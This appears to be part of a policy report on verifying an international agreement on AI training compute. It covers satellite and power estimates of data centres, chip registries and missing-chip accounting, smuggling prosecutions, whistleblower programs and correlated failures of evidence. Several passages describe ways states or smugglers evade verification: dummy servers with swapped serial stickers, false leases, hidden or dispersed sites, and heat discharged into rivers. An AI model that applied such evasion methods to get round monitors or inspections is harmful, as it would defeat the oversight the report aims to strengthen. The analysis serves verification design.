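Whether an audit could do this well depends on what the auditors can see. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives them the same two tasks as nuclear inspectors: checking that the declarations are correct and that they are complete. Dean and Larsen worry especially about work done on outside computers and research listed under a harmless category, because either could happen without an explicit lie.

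Their proposal also relies on legal penalties for false disclosures. These penalties could deter a company whose government wants the truth, but under the example agreement the government might be helping the company falsify its records. A foreign verifier would therefore need evidence other than the company's own records. Power meters can provide some of this evidence, most easily for the idle share. The A100s that Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured drew between 63 and 96 watts when idle and about 370 watts when fully busy, so a server full of chips that were supposedly idle for a month would be easy to check. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and could compare the metered power with the heat leaving the building.

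### Estimating a site's size from satellite images

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates the size of large data centers from public information. According to its *Methodology*, analysts search news and satellite images for data centers, then study each site's images, building permits and company statements more closely. Cooling equipment is often the best clue, because nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, measure the fans' diameter and each unit's floor space, and use a model to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This gives them a rough figure for power, from which they estimate the number of chips.

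The true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, mainly because a photograph does not show how fast a fan turns. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes this margin from Epoch AI. For xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the estimate ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Other records can narrow the range. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a site profile updated in September 2026, combines the cooling model with regulatory filings and chip data, and arrives at 237 megawatts and computing power equal to about 199,000 H100 chips.

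Images are particularly useful for exposing false statements about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, whose developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken less than three weeks earlier shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs from the same spring showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had sought permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra ones after public complaints.

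Once a building is finished, much less changes on the outside. Ordinary images show how much cooling equipment a site has, but not whether it is running. Thermal images could help, because they record the heat coming off roofs, chillers and substations. The satellite company SatVu launched HotSat-2 in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters, which should be fine enough to pick out individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as future work, so nobody yet knows how accurately it could measure a site's power. At best it would show that a building is using a lot of electricity, but not what the chips are computing.

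### Factories, tunnels and small sites

All these estimates assume that someone has already identified the building as a data center. From above, a data hall can look like a warehouse because both are large, flat-roofed buildings. Nearby substations and cooling units may belong to another business. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers from images alone without knowing where to look. Thermal images would not be enough to identify one in an industrial district, where many buildings are hot.

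The difference in scale makes the problem worse. The Omaha figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the 20,000 chips in the example would need roughly 24 megawatts. This would be a modest addition to the heat and power supply of a neighboring factory that uses several hundred megawatts. Analysts would be more likely to notice the data center during construction, when the foundations and rows of new cooling units are visible.

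Putting a data center underground would hide the building but not get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that large data centers are discoverable because the massive chillers that cool their equipment are hard to hide. A tunnel would need an outlet for 24 megawatts of heat and a matching power supply, and digging it would also leave traces. But a state could spread the heat over several vents, or discharge it into a river or the cooling water of an existing power station. Some ordinary data centers already have indoor chillers, indoor substations and buried cables. The remaining evidence may therefore raise a question about a location already under suspicion but not be enough to find the site in a search of a whole country.

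Computing spread across many small sites is probably the hardest to detect. Satellite methods work best for data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so the example site is already too small for them. If it were split among 20 ordinary commercial buildings, each would need little more than one megawatt. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computation. In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered worldwide, even though no government was trying to deceive its researchers.

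Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching developers who split up their work to avoid regulation. Their approach depends on cloud providers, and as Rahman and Tajdari point out, it works only if each provider can recognize training on its own machines. That assumption may be fair when a customer is evading a rule the provider wants to uphold, but it fails when a state hides its own training run, because the state can choose hosts that won't report it or put the chips in its own buildings.

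## What chip supply records can account for

Very few factories can make the chips used in a hidden data center, so a verifier who cannot find the site can instead trace each chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend relying on tracing chips more than on searching for secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. They think a search might be enough if the agreement were concerned only with very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 chips.

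### Why chips can be tracked at all

Fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. The most advanced plants need machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A state that wanted a secret supply of advanced chips would have to replace several of these suppliers at once. Scher and Thiergart think tracking the critical machines could probably prevent covert production for years, though they worry that highly capable AI might help a state find another way to make chips.

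Many of these companies are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. An agreement between two states would therefore need help from governments that had not signed it.

### A registry from factory to rack

A *chip registry* lists every AI chip with its serial number, model, owner, location and condition. A *chain of custody* keeps the list accurate as chips move. The fabrication plant enters a new chip, the packaging plant confirms that it arrived and joins it to its memory, the server builder records which server it went into, and the data center records the rack. If the sender and the receiver both sign at each handover, the registry will soon show when one company shipped a chip that the next never received. Scher and Thiergart rate such a registry as highly feasible and expect it to take less than a year to develop.

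Inspectors test the registry by picking entries at random and checking that the chips are there. Suppose a state has removed 10,000 of a million registered chips. By the formula given earlier for sampling work records, checking 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But if 0.5% of chips are normally away for repair or listed in the wrong place, one missing chip is weak evidence that the state removed it. Inspectors would then need roughly 1,000 checks to distinguish the normal 0.5% from the 1.5% that would be missing if the state had removed another 1%. This is still a modest amount of work, but the inspectors would have to arrive at short notice, or the state could move the same chips from site to site ahead of them. Where visits would be too rare to prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras and guarded perimeters.

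No such registry exists yet. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed that the US government require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. A narrower US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

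### Accounting for missing chips

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for plutonium and uranium. They take what a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference *material unaccounted for*. It is almost never zero, because scales are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes, so inspectors check whether it is larger than measurement error would explain.

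For chips, the sum is

missing = delivered − retired − counted

Suppose manufacturers delivered one million chips to a state, the registry records 10,000 as retired, and inspectors count 985,000. The inspectors opened only some of the racks, so their count is an estimate, with a standard error of 5,000. That leaves 5,000 chips unaccounted for, a gap of one standard error. A state with no missing chips would show a gap at least this large about one time in six, so the verifier has no grounds for an accusation.

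It has no reason to be reassured either. The true number missing could plausibly be anything from zero to about 15,000. The inspectors were just as likely to get this count if 10,000 chips were missing as if none were, because 5,000 is halfway between the two. Ten thousand chips could do the 90-day run calculated at the beginning, and 5,000 could do it in 180 days.

If the verifier wanted no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have to ignore any gap below about 8,200 chips. It would then catch a real loss of 10,000 chips only 64% of the time. A state would have to take about 16,500 chips for the verifier to catch it 95% of the time.

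Large nuclear plants have the same difficulty. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for in one respect, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A full check of the registry would show which chips were missing, and the verifier could ask the last recorded owner about each one. Checking more chips also reduces sampling error, but halving the error takes four times as many checks.

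More counting would not help with false entries. If half of the 10,000 chips recorded as retired still worked, the state would have another 5,000 to use and the gap would stay the same, so inspectors would need to watch retired chips being destroyed. The verifier should also keep calculating the gap from the original deliveries. If it wrote off each year's gap and started again from the latest count, a state could take 3,000 chips every year without ever showing a large loss. Calculated from the original deliveries, the expected gap after four years is 12,000 chips, or 2.4 standard errors.

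### How many chips have been smuggled to China

US export controls provide the best evidence of how well real records track chips. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced AI chips to China despite the controls, which began in October 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of the country's AI computing power and 66 times the 10,000 chips in the 90-day run.

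Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first estimated how many chips left legitimate channels by adding up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, then raised it on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated how many chips were on sale inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold, then adding an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave 700,000.

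Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80%, and says the evidence does not let it choose among them with confidence.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated smuggling through shell companies that buy small batches from resellers and through cloud companies that buy in bulk and send some of the chips on. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method for its count of sellers.

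These figures cover smuggling that broke a rule China never accepted, and reselling the chips inside China is legal. A state that signed the example agreement might police its own companies, but it could also have its officials hide chips, which would probably make detection harder than it has been so far.

### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds AI servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom they call a "fixer". The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the allegations.

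Prosecutors say the men had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. In 2024 and 2025, the Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained about 80,000 chips. At least $510 million worth, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

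Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, so they put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the indictment alleges Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so the buyer would appear to have enough data center space for its purchases.

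An audit in August 2025 counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say these were dummies, non-working copies of servers that had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto dummies. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. During the inspection, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

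Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the men deceived it.

If the allegations are true, the August auditors carried out the kind of count that a registry depends on and were falsely reassured. Because stickers can be faked, inspectors could instead choose servers at random, switch them on and request an attestation from each chip, which a dummy could not produce. They could also ask whether the site has enough electricity. At the 1.2 kilowatts per chip implied by the Omaha figures, 80,000 chips would need nearly 100 megawatts, which no rented warehouse has.

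### Chips sold before the registry began

A registry that started with new production would miss every chip already sold. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. A first inventory that found 99% of that total would miss the equivalent of 220,000 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart would first have each state report its data centers and the chips in them. Inspectors would check a random sample, and the owners might then move their chips into a small number of monitored buildings. Intelligence agencies would look for sites that states had left out. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be quite difficult at first, but they think that strong political support, new laws and the small number of manufacturers could help locate a significant fraction of existing chips, though that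 is well short of 99%. They also warn that a lost chip is hard to find again because it looks like any other computer equipment from a distance.

The manufacturers' sales records are an obvious place to start, but they often cover only the first sale. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server builders and other partners (Tom's Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*), and individual chips become much harder to trace once they are installed in servers.

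China would also have to declare smuggled chips that its companies had obtained in breach of US law, and the declaration could expose the people who supplied them. The United States might have to promise not to use the inventory for prosecutions, because otherwise China would have a reason to leave those chips out even if it meant to keep the agreement.

### Chips made inside the inspected party

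China also makes its own AI chips, and these never cross a border. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is far behind Nvidia. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which the paper calls very aggressive assumptions, it would produce only 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This gap matters a great deal for competition between China and the United States, but much less for verification. If 1% of two million chips left the factory unrecorded, China would have 20,000 chips that no verifier knew about, although each would be weaker than Nvidia's best.

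Scher and Thiergart propose registering the important factories, inspecting them and monitoring them continuously. Defective chips would make it hard to verify a factory's output. Suppose a plant processes 10,000 silicon wafers with 60 chips on each, and reports that half of the 600,000 chips work. If 52% actually work, the state has 12,000 unreported chips, and the verifier would have to test the rejects to find out. Counting memory would provide a second check. If each finished chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the unreported chips need 96,000 stacks, and any imported stacks should appear in a foreign supplier's sales records.

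### Customs, tax and supplier records

Where there is no registry, investigators must assemble a chip's history from records that others kept for other purposes. For example, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Thairath Online traces that figure to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

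The gap of 50,000 chips is ten times the one in the worked example, but some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to a site, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. Nvidia had earlier said it found no evidence of diversion, but in December 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert Nvidia servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

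Public trade records usually reveal much less. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the sales in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents, and CNAS reports that some smugglers have labeled their shipments as tea or toys.

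Smugglers can also buy chips through a domestic sale, which creates no export record. One smuggler agreed to buy over 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from Lenovo for about $160 million in what looked like an ordinary sale within the United States, according to The Wire China. Lenovo says the buyer falsified his identity and paperwork.

Financial records sometimes reveal what customs records miss. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that Chinese tax invoices showed Sharetronic, a firm that sells and rents AI servers, had obtained almost 300 servers with banned Nvidia chips. The invoices did not show where the servers came from. Leases, power contracts and orders for cooling equipment can show whether a buyer has anywhere to run its chips. An auditor could have exposed the false leases in the Super Micro case by checking them with the landlord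 or the power company.

Under the example agreement, the inspected party would control its own customs and tax offices and could order them to falsify their records. It would have much more trouble changing the matching records at a foreign port, bank or supplier, so the verifier should compare the two wherever both exist. If a state makes, sells and installs chips at home, there may be no foreign records to compare, and the verifier would have to look for people who had handled the chips.

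## What insiders' reports are worth

A forbidden training run needs engineers to write the code, technicians to install and repair the servers, and officials to approve the plan and find the money. Any of them could tell the verifier, even if the chips never crossed a border and left no foreign records. This source of evidence needs little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

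### Whistleblowers, interviews and recruited sources

A *whistleblower* chooses to report a violation. In an *interview*, the verifier questions employees, who may unintentionally reveal something, for instance by describing a work schedule that does not fit the declared run. A *recruited source* secretly passes information to a foreign intelligence agency.

Whistleblower programs and interviews work best if the inspected party cooperates, because it can decide whether its employees may meet the verifier in private. Unlike whistleblower programs, interviews can reach people who would never volunteer anything. Accomplices can agree on a story beforehand, but Baker and colleagues think they may struggle to tell it convincingly. Better lie detectors would make interviews much stronger, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them, because they could be abused.

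Intelligence agencies do not need the inspected party's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them rather than through its own work. But their information is harder to use, because an agency protecting a source may be unable to show other states why they should believe it.

### Who would know about a violation

Of the evidence streams described so far, only insiders' reports bear on all four cheating routes, because each violation requires people to carry it out, and those people could report it. Attestation provides no information about an unregistered chip, power readings are weak evidence about a second run inside a declared one, and supply records do not show what a chip computed.

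Baker and colleagues list the employees who would probably know about a violation. Researchers on a declared project could notice that the declaration misstates what they trained, exposing a false report or a forbidden run inside a declared one. Secret use of a known site would also involve the staff who manage the cluster. A hidden site would probably involve the most people, since it needs builders, guards, maintenance crews, suppliers, and office staff for contracts and payments.

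Tampering with the other evidence streams takes people too. To forge attestations, a state might need specialists to extract the keys and technicians to open the machines. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to contact most of them. Changing a chip's design at the factory normally requires several layers of approval. Even the alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case involved two people.

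### A simple model and its limits

Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each has the same chance *p* of reporting it in time, whatever the others do. The formula used earlier for sampling work records then gives the chance that at least one of them reports it:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of a report is 78% when 300 people know and 14% when 30 do. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If that many people knew, the chance of a report at the same *p* would be 76%, 93% and 99.8%, respectively.

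These figures are probably too optimistic, because people who work together share loyalties and fears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the staff feel fairly safe and each has a 1% chance of reporting, and a 50% chance that they are so loyal or frightened that nobody will report. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report from 300 people falls from 78% to about 48%. Telling more people would barely raise that chance, because it can never exceed 50%.

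A state can also tell only people with long service and families at home, watch them closely, and give everyone else a cover story. An engineer who tunes one piece of the training software may never learn that the run is undeclared, and so would not count toward *n*. If 30 such carefully chosen people each had a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be about 3%. Even if that chance were 14%, silence would be nearly as probable with a violation as without one (a likelihood ratio of 0.86), so it should hardly reassure the verifier.

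The formula also counts any report as a success, but the verifier still has to recognize that the report is true. Suppose 100,000 people work for companies the agreement covers, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of making a false or mistaken report. The verifier would receive about ten such reports a year even if nobody was cheating.

### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Nobody has measured *p* for AI workers. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at people who had reported wrongdoing in other fields. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Using interviews and news reports, they recorded 58 details about each case, such as the person's job, motives and later treatment.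 Where they could not answer a question for every case, they give a range.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers had moral motives, and at least a third also bore a grudge. Money was among the motives in 27% of cases, though only four whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only 13% sought anonymity, and half of those later lost it.

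Some of the findings suggest that a 90-day training run could be hard to catch through whistleblowers. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organization. Under the example agreement, such a report could warn the people responsible and give them time to hide the evidence. At least 67% made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but a year is about four times as long as the run.

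The study cannot provide a value for *p* because it covers only people whose reports succeeded, most of them famous. To calculate a reporting rate, researchers would also have to count everyone who knew and stayed silent, and those people rarely become publicly known. A sample of successful whistleblowers could look much the same whether one witness in ten reports or one in ten thousand.

The selection probably distorts some of the other results too. Beri and Baker suspect that anonymous whistleblowers are underrepresented, since a named person makes a better news story. The finding about moral motives seems more solid, because an earlier study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers found that integrity, justice and altruism were their main reasons for coming forward. But 73% of the cases took place in the United States, so they are a poor guide to how engineers in China would behave.

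Beri and Baker also report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. In fiscal year 2024 it received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. Many tips that earn no award are true, but a verifier that invited reports on this scale would need a large staff to sort them.

### A program of routine private visits

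Baker and colleagues propose a whistleblower program intended to make reporting safer. A state could put its engineers under video surveillance and tamper with their computers, so encrypted messages might not protect them. Instead, the agreement would require the inspected party to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifier controls, perhaps an office near their workplace. All visits would be the same length, so someone who reported a violation would not stand out from colleagues who had nothing to report.

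The visits could also use staff who do not know that anything is wrong. An engineer might read a declaration that a cluster served customers in April, and remember that it was training a model. To protect company secrets, the engineer would read the declaration on a computer guarded by a company representative, with the screen hidden from both the company and the verifier. The verifier would receive only a hash, to confirm that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere. The state would then take a greater risk by telling most of the staff a cover story, because any of them might notice that it did not match the declaration.

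The inspected party could send impostors or leave out people with relevant knowledge. To prevent this, the verifier could check names against scientific publications and social media, and ask questions that only someone in the job they claim to have could answer. Visits would have to focus on the most relevant staff, since covering everyone would be impractical. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC alone has around 100,000 employees.

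Baker and colleagues suggest money and asylum as incentives for insiders to report. The program could discourage invented allegations by paying only after independent evidence had confirmed a report. Beri and Baker would generally pay a larger share of the fine than the SEC does, because AI workers may be giving up very lucrative careers. But breaking a treaty may not lead to a fine, so the parties would have to set aside money for rewards in advance.

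The two states would also agree that employees may describe a suspected violation but may not hand over models, data or code. If the states also agreed on which questions the verifier may ask, employees could tell their company when the verifier was trying to learn trade secrets. Baker and colleagues concede that a state might still defeat the program if it made a major effort to select loyal people and limit what each of them knows.

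### Legal protection in the United States and Europe

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that no general US federal law protects private-sector AI workers who warn of a danger that is not illegal. It describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million in shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

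Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with back pay and compensation, according to his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill with nearly the same protections, extended to contractors. In mid-October the National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the act.

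California's SB 53 protects warnings only about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to use a portal that accepts anonymous complaints (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026).

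An undeclared training run might not count as a danger under any of these standards, because the model may never harm anyone. But if each state made such runs illegal under its own law, a worker who reported one would be reporting a legal violation, and many existing laws protect workers who do that.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act on August 2, 2026, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a confidential online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's general protections against retaliation have covered these reports since that date. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to explain what it has done within three months,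 or six in exceptional cases. A 90-day run could be over before that explanation arrives. Protection also varies between countries. A 2024 Commission report, cited by the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, found that several member states needed to improve their safeguards against retaliation.

These measures mostly help people who report to their own authorities. Under the example agreement, the engineer's own government may be the one cheating and could treat a report to the verifier as espionage. Both states would have to make such reports legal, and engineers would have to believe that the law would protect them.

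### One true report and one false one

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear center near Dimona from 1976 to 1985. American inspectors had visited the center several times in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separated plutonium for bombs. Vanunu worked in that plant and secretly took photographs there. In 1986 he gave them to the *Sunday Times* of London, which had nuclear scientists question him and study the pictures before it published his account. The scientists concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. Days before publication, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome, drugged him and took him to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

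Vanunu exposed a hidden plant inside a known site after inspectors had missed it, which is what a verifier would want from an insider. But by then the plant had been running for about two decades, and hundreds of people must have known about it. A verifier looking for a training run has only months. Vanunu's punishment could also deter people from reporting their own governments.

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks. Germany passed about 100 reports from him to the United States, but largely kept American officials from questioning him. Satellite images showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out, but analysts found ways to reconcile it with his account. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the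 claim to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account, as part of the case for invading Iraq. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

Both men had technical training and gave detailed accounts. The main difference between them was how their accounts were checked. Vanunu had photographs, and the experts who judged his story could question him directly. Most of the American analysts who relied on Curveball never met him, and they discounted the physical evidence against him. Other sources seemed to support his story, but US military intelligence had already judged one of them a fabricator.

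A verifier should therefore value a tip mainly for the checks it makes possible. If an engineer names a building, analysts can look for its cooling equipment and power supply. If a technician gives serial numbers, the verifier can look them up in the chip registry. Curveball's case also exposes a problem with offering asylum. The program can withhold a cash reward until it has confirmed a report, but someone in danger may need asylum before anyone can check the story.

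### When fewer people need to know

AI models are doing more of the engineering needed to train new models, so a future violation may involve far fewer people. If automation cut the number of people who knew from 300 to 30, each would have to be about ten times as likely to report, at nearly 5%, to keep the chance of at least one report at 78%. If only ten people knew and *p* stayed at 0.5%, that chance would be about 5%. A state could also vet ten people much more thoroughly than 300.

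Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI can do all the engineering, humans could still have roles such as leading the organization, building and maintaining data centers, and overseeing the AI systems. Insider reports might therefore remain useful for longer in detecting hidden sites than in detecting a padded declaration, which a few people could arrange from their desks.

Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and try to report them. A state could remove this behavior or never add it, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

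## When kinds of evidence are independent

Evidence streams make up for one another's failures only if they tend to fail for different reasons. For example, an insider might report a forbidden training run that chip reports, power meters and shipping records all missed. But a verifier gains little from having these four streams instead of one if the same trick defeats them all.

### Conditional independence

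Let A be an alarm from one stream and B an alarm from another. The two streams are *conditionally independent* if both of these equations hold:

P(A and B | violation) = P(A | violation) × P(B | violation)

P(A and B | compliance) = P(A | compliance) × P(B | compliance)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know whether there is a violation, learning that A went off does not change the probability that B went off.

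Alarms from two streams of evidence, A and B, can be independent once we know whether a state is cheating, yet still tend to occur together before we know. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the state is cheating, and each stream raises an alarm in 50% of violations and 5% of compliant cases. The chance of alarm B is 9.5% at first, but rises to about 29% after alarm A, because A has made a violation more likely. The verifier wants the alarms to be related in this way. But it is a problem if, among real violations, B is more likely to fail when A has failed.

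Streams of evidence can be independent in their misses but not in their false alarms. Suppose a clerk types the wrong number of chips into an honest declaration. The chip reports, the power readings and the registry will then all conflict with it, giving the verifier three false alarms with a single innocent cause. The same three streams might still miss real violations for separate reasons.

"Violation" also has to mean one particular way of cheating. Supply records can expose a hidden site, while meters can expose secret use of a declared one. If we know only that the state cheated somehow, an alarm from the supply records suggests a hidden site, which makes an alarm from the meters less likely. This dependence arises because "violation" covers both ways of cheating, so the verifier should look for independence within each one separately.

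### Different sources can share a weakness

Whether two sensors provide independent evidence depends on how a state cheats. A power meter and a thermal camera both measure the same energy, so the camera helps if somebody has tampered with the meter. But if the state does its declared work with less energy than it declared and uses the rest for a hidden job, both the power and the heat will match the declaration, and neither sensor will reveal the job.

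Evidence from separate institutions may not be independent. A state's customs office and tax office answer to one government, which can order both to falsify their records. Even without deception, separate institutions may rely on the same information. The three estimates of chip smuggling into China came from three organizations, but two of them borrowed figures or methods from the third.

Streams of evidence back each other up only where they can detect the same violation. A satellite search for hidden sites and meters at declared sites cover different routes to a violation. They may fail for unrelated reasons, but the meters do not provide a second chance of finding a hidden site.

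### What a shared cause costs

Suppose three streams of evidence each detect half of the violations on one route. If they are independent, all three miss a violation with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they detect 87.5%.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a compromised chip design, blinds all three in 30% of violations. For each stream still to detect half overall, it must detect 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, of the remaining violations. Together they catch

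0.7 × (1 − 0.286³) ≈ 68%

The chance of missing a violation has risen from 12.5% to about 32%, although each stream performs as well as before when engineers test it alone. Adding more streams of the same kind hardly helps. Six independent streams would catch 98.4% of violations, but with the shared cause they can catch at most 70%.

A weaker stream that avoids the shared cause can add more than a stronger one that doesn't. Two of the streams above together catch 64% of violations, and a third stream of the same kind raises this to 68%. An independent stream that catches only 40% would instead raise it to 79%. Even an independent stream that catches 12% would add slightly more than the third stream does.

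The verifier can look for shared causes by staging violations against all the streams at once. If two streams each miss 20 of 100 staged violations and their misses are independent, both should miss the same violation about four times. If that happens 12 times, the streams probably share a weakness. Testing them separately would show two 20% miss rates but not how often the misses overlap.

Dependence sometimes helps the verifier, because avoiding one stream of evidence can expose a state to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which would be hard to find in satellite images. But few companies have ever built one, so the state might have to hire a company whose staff could report it. Suppose two streams each detect half of violations, but the second detects 70% of those the first misses. Together they detect 85%, compared with 75% if they were independent.

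### Are the six layers independent?

Baker and colleagues define a *layer* as a set of similar methods with one for each of their four subgoals, so a complete layer could in principle verify a whole agreement. Their six layers are:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips
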